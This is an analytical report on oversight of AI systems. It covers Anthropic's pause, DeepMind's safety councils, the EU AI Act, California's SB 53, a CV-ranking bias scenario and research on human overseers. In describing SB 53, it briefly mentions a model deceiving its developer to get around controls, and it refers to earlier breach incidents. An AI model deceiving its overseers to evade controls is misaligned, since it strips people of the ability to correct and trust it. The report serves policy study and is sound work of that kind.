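Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic would slow down in three ways.

| Decision | How long | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
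| Pause general release of new frontier models | Until filters against misuse improve | Models already on sale |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model, as a trial | Other uses of the model |

Anthropic delayed training because it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the second decision, which applies to "general" release and so seems to let Anthropic supply a new model to selected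 customers.

The passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) attributes the training delay only to "we". Amodei announced all three decisions, and the safety policy allowed him and the officer to make them without a vote of the board or the trust. It is not public whether either body asked for the delay or heard about it in advance.

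The same two people can apparently reverse the decisions. The policy requires none of the three decisions, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current, so the company had not written them into its rules. If it started training a week early, employees could not report it as a breach. The 2023 version would have obliged the company to pause if it lacked safeguards, and staff could have held it to that. The board could prevent an early restart by instructing Amodei to wait, and the trust could press the directors to do so. Neither has to approve the restart unless Anthropic justifies it mainly by what its competitors are doing.

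The easiest improvement would be for the board to adopt the conditions for restarting as a temporary addition to the policy. Staff could then report an early restart as a breach. Anthropic could still relax the conditions, but that would take a board decision rather than two people acting alone.

How much the training delay achieves depends on its purpose. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its place in that race while hardly changing when somebody first builds a dangerous model.

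The delay probably does little to slow the industry down, because other companies keep training and Anthropic's own researchers can use the time to make the postponed run more efficient. Its value depends mostly on whether the weights are harder to steal in January and whether the next model behaves better.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a stronger one. Amodei proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is trying out less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed. The wait is also less than half the 30 days that Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report. Anthropic's own staff could run many tests in 14 days, but an independent opinion would probably arrive after the model had started work on its successor.

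Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which weakens the argument that caution hurts a listed company financially. Some safety campaigners had doubted the company before the announcement. Nolan recounts that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and that a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei continues to reject a full stop to AI development, but wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He and the officer would presumably be the first to decide whether Anthropic had reached that point.

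### Google DeepMind's councils

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns decisions to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its three examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and the parent company's Trust and Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.

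The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs that they are approaching one. A model whose results cross an alert threshold needs a response plan, which one or more of the councils must review and approve. If the model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. General release is allowed only after the appropriate body finds that case adequate. A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

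In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in Google's judgement, did not reach the critical level. According to its technical report on the model, Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, while the model stayed available. The report doesn't include the arguments that the approving council heard, so readers can't tell whether anyone proposed restricting the model.

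Google DeepMind has named the people who lead its two councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which also periodically reviews how the framework is working. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, have chaired the other. The company does not appear to publish full lists of members, minutes or votes. Because the framework joins its examples with "and/or", outsiders can't tell which council has to approve a given model.

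The councils do get some evidence from people who didn't build the model. Google's reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance" tests run by staff outside the development team, who keep the questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the company also gave early access to the UK's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research. It published that model's results under the framework in a separate report.

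Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's first safety document until weeks later. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking an international pledge on transparency. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. A safety report published after launch can still inform users, but people outside the company can't use it to argue against the release before it happens.

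Google's earlier attempts at outside oversight had little success. In 2019 it announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it nine days later after staff objected to one of its members. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. DeepMind's founders had wanted this partly to prevent a single company from controlling very powerful AI.

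### The two companies compared

| Part of independence | Anthropic's trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Trustees elect their successors; founders helped choose the first ones | Led by executives who answer to the company |
| Money | Trustees hold no equity | Members work for the company that profits from the model |
| Information | Risk reports, internal criticism and regular briefings; can request outside review | Direct access to staff and test results |
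| Force of decisions | Approves risk reports only when competitors' conduct is central; otherwise acts through the board | Approval required for response plans and safety cases |

The most independent people overseeing Anthropic are the members of its trust, but they rarely have to approve anything. If they do nothing, a release normally goes ahead, as it does when OpenAI's committee doesn't act. Google DeepMind requires approval from a council made up of insiders, so the release of a model at a critical level should wait until a council acts.

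A required approval is a weaker check when the approver depends on the person asking for it. Legg and Ibrahim work for a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and no outside body can replace them if they approve too much. They may still be willing to block a model, and as senior figures they have the stature that American bank regulators looked for in people who challenge a bank's models. Anthropic's two approvers have the same conflict of interest, though they face a board whose majority they do not elect.

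Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of the shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Anthropic's founders hold a similar share in Anthropic. Page and Brin can vote on every Alphabet director, while Anthropic's founders can vote on only three of their company's seven. If the leaders of both companies decided to release a model that their own safety staff considered dangerous, Anthropic would have a group of outsiders with the legal power to replace most of its board. Google's safety staff would have to persuade executives, the founders, or directors whom the founders have enough votes to elect over everyone else's opposition.

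## What European and Californian law requires

Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils are private arrangements, but in the European Union a public authority can now overrule both companies. Constantin reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California's law requires large developers to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents, but it doesn't go as far as the EU's.

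The Commission's power comes from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, whose mistakes can damage people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, decides on loans or sorts job applicants' CVs. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it at work. For the sepsis alert, Epic would have been the provider and Michigan Medicine the deployer.

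### From design to incident report

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily help them resist it.

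Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using the system and tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The article sets no maximum number of cases per overseer. A company with two reviewers and enough alerts for 28 could argue that it had complied, unless a court decided that "support" includes time for review.

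Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for continuing to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. This can reveal faults that occur too rarely at any one customer to be noticed there. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately, and to tell its customers. The provider chooses between a rollback, a filter and retraining.

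Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of individuals' rights that affects people in several countries.

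The first report is allowed to be incomplete. This rule addresses OpenAI's stated reason for its delay over the Medicare breach, that it wanted to finish investigating first.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to retrain a faulty model quickly should therefore keep a copy of the old one. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

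### Which duties apply now

Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14, 20 and 26 a few days before they were due to apply to hiring software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

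The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, confirms that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for changing too little. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

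The lack of standards is a good reason to delay detailed requirements for accuracy or robustness, but a weaker reason to delay Article 26, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to name a competent person and let them switch the system off.

The amendment also weakened a training duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. Now companies need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Until December 2027, this is the closest the Act comes to requiring that the people overseeing a hiring system be competent to do so.

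The status of the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 is confusing. The amendment didn't postpone them, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert also notes that the amendment brought them forward for AI in regulated products.

But two other provisions make it doubtful whether they bind anybody yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Article 111 also now exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a hiring tool on sale today from incident reporting too. The drafters may not have intended that, but a company facing a fine would make that argument. Systems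 intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

A provider that wants to report anyway may have trouble finding out how. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, but had not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum summarized the amendment. By then, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a national contact point without reservations. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

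### The Commission's power over a model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. National authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act at the same time, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a discussion with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

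This is the strongest outside power over a frontier model in any of the cases so far, but it affects only the EU market. OpenAI could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it in the United States.

The Act is also harder to apply to a model that only the developer's staff use, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach, because the duties mostly depend on the developer putting a model on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report that incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission would have to ask such questions before ordering a recall, but they are only an early step towards one.

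The Commission's AI Office also supervises some products built on these models. It is responsible for a hiring assistant if the developer selling it also made the underlying model, but a national authority is responsible if an unrelated start-up builds the assistant on the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and order access to a system. It can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will.

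### What the code of practice asks of developers

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Developers can follow the code to show how they meet their duties, but the European Parliament points out that only an official standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for such a standard for general-purpose models.

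Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside the company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into four roles. A board committee or a similar body handles risk oversight. Risk owners are the executives who manage the risks of their own research or products. Someone like a chief risk officer, who should not also run the business that creates the risk, handles risk support and monitoring. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, provide risk assurance by checking whether the whole arrangement works and telling the board.

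The developer must describe this division in its safety framework. It must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee fits the oversight role, and Altman or his delegate appears to own the risk. Who provides the assurance is less clear. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures is close to what the code describes. But if its chief science officer is still also its Responsible Scaling Officer, the company would need someone else to monitor risk.

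The requirement for resources may be the most useful part, because it gives a committee member something to cite when asking for staff. Commitment 8 doesn't appear to require that anyone in the four roles be able to stop a release, so a developer could fill them all and still let its chief executive overrule everyone.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining their internal governance and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single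 incident.

If a large developer breaks its published framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which makes part of the company's own rules enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. It can also keep the framework narrower than its voluntary policies.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. This requirement covers models that the public never sees, which the European rules cover less clearly.

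SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and harm when a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify. Neither would a user who describes a shooting to a chatbot, so the law would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

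The table compares the main deadlines. The second group comes from the code of practice, which adds a timetable to the Act's general duty to report incidents "without undue delay".

| Rule | What has happened | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 days |
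| | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | Other serious incident | Same | 15 days |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | Other serious incident | Same | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
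| | Other critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. After an attack like the one on Medicare, a company could have met every deadline without telling the agency it had broken into. The agency would then have had to rely on a regulator to pass on the news.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors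 every quarter.

This part of the law does not protect a safety researcher who takes a concern to an outside colleague or a journalist. That gap matters given OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections, which cover all kinds of workers, to people who report breaches of the Act.

### A hiring system that rejects women

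Suppose a software company in Dublin starts selling a CV-ranking tool in January 2028, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire in Spain and Italy. All the postponed duties apply by then. In February, an update makes the tool mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which most hurts women returning to work after looking after children. The chain receives 1,000 applications a month from men and 1,000 from women, and the tool now shortlists 22% of the men and 12% of the women.

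The recruiters are the first people who could notice, but they see one vacancy at a time. In a vacancy with ten men and ten women, the tool shortlists about two men and one woman on average. By chance, the women do at least as well as the men in nearly four out of ten such vacancies. A careful recruiter could check every list and find nothing wrong. But over a month, 220 men and 120 women make the shortlists, and anyone who adds up the totals will see the gap.

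Article 26 requires the chain to monitor the tool, and Article 72 requires the Dublin company to monitor it across all its customers. Neither article requires them to compare shortlisting rates every month. If the tool were rejecting applicants from an ethnic minority, the two companies might not have the data to detect it. The amended Act lets both companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find bias, under strict conditions, but it explicitly places no obligation on deployers to look for it.

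On 1 March an analyst at the chain adds up the totals. Any recruiter may now ignore the ranking of an individual applicant. The chain's named overseer needs the "authority" mentioned in Article 26, but the Act leaves it unclear whether this covers the tool's use on one recruiter's screen or in every shop in two countries. If the chain has reason to think the tool threatens applicants' rights, the chain itself must suspend it and then tell the Dublin company and the authorities.

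The Dublin company has to correct or disable the tool and warn its other customers, whose copies probably have the same fault. It also has to report the incident to the authorities in Spain and Italy, where it occurred. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, gives a recruitment system that discriminates by gender across many applicants as an example of a serious incident. The ordinary deadline would be 16 March, but because the fault harms people in two countries other than the provider's own, it may count as a widespread infringement, which would make the deadline 3 March.

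The two-day reporting deadline can start when the chain learns of the problem, even if the software company doesn't know yet. If the chain's managers argue for ten days before telling the software company in Dublin, the company could miss the deadline before it hears of the problem. A sensible contract would require the chain to call the company within hours. If the report arrives on 3 March, the authorities have until 10 March to act, and they must also inform the public bodies that protect equality. The incident rules don't require anyone to tell the women whom the tool rejected.

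If the same thing happened in December 2026, Article 26 would not require the chain to appoint an overseer or suspend the tool, and the software company could dispute whether it had to report the incident. Laws against discrimination would still apply, and the chain could still choose to switch the tool off. SB 53 would not cover such a case anywhere, because rejected job applications are not a catastrophic risk.

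### Whether a human overseer corrects the machine

Articles 14 and 26 assume that a person who watches a high-risk system will catch at least some of its mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), for which he surveyed 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made by a machine alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required the human's contribution to be "meaningful".

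Green objects first that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, defer to it when they shouldn't, and often make decisions worse or less fair when they override it. He also objects that the policies let a government agency buy a dubious algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and call it safe. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

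He proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval through a democratic process.

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, later tested the premise on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The team then interviewed some participants and held workshops with experts on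 fair AI and with policymakers.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

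The most damaging result for Article 14 is that people followed fair and unfair tools at the same rate. In the supermarket example, the gap between men and women on the tool's shortlist is ten percentage points. If recruiters follow 70% of its recommendations and treat men and women equally in the rest, the gap falls to seven points, but only because they ignore some of the advice at random. They would ignore just as much good advice from a fair tool. If they could tell that this tool was faulty and followed only 20% of its advice, the gap would fall to two points.

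One reply is that neither Green nor the experiment shows what well-designed oversight can do. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight fails easily and that bad oversight can create an illusion of control. But they define oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to choose people, train them and give them a place in its structure. In their layered scheme, a recruiter could check individual results while somebody else studied the totals. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say each overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

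This is a fair reply to the experiment, in which professionals judged individual cases. The supermarket's figures show that even excellent recruiters can't see a pattern that appears only in the monthly totals. The participants' priorities also suggest that an employer could make a difference by having managers say in writing that fairness outranks speed, and by making sure recruiters know how to object, rather than leaving them to guess.

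This reply is weak because it can be used to explain away any failure. Whenever overseers miss something, one can say that they lacked training, time or authority. Gaube and colleagues themselves write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". A better test would be to repeat the Joint Research Centre's experiment with one group that had training, written rules for overriding and a monthly table of results. If that group still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, Article 14 would be hard to defend as a safeguard against bias.

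Johann Laux, who also worked on that framework, accepts more of Green's pessimism in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that institutions should assume that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes that overseers justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups, and that outsiders be able to challenge them. This arrangement is closer to a committee than to a single recruiter who can stop the system, and it would cost much more.

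The AI Act contains a small part of what Green wanted. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how people will oversee it. A private supermarket chain that uses AI to hire staff would not have to do the assessment. Those that do must send the results to the national authority, but they don't have to produce evidence that the oversight works or wait for anyone's approval. The duty has been postponed to December 2027.
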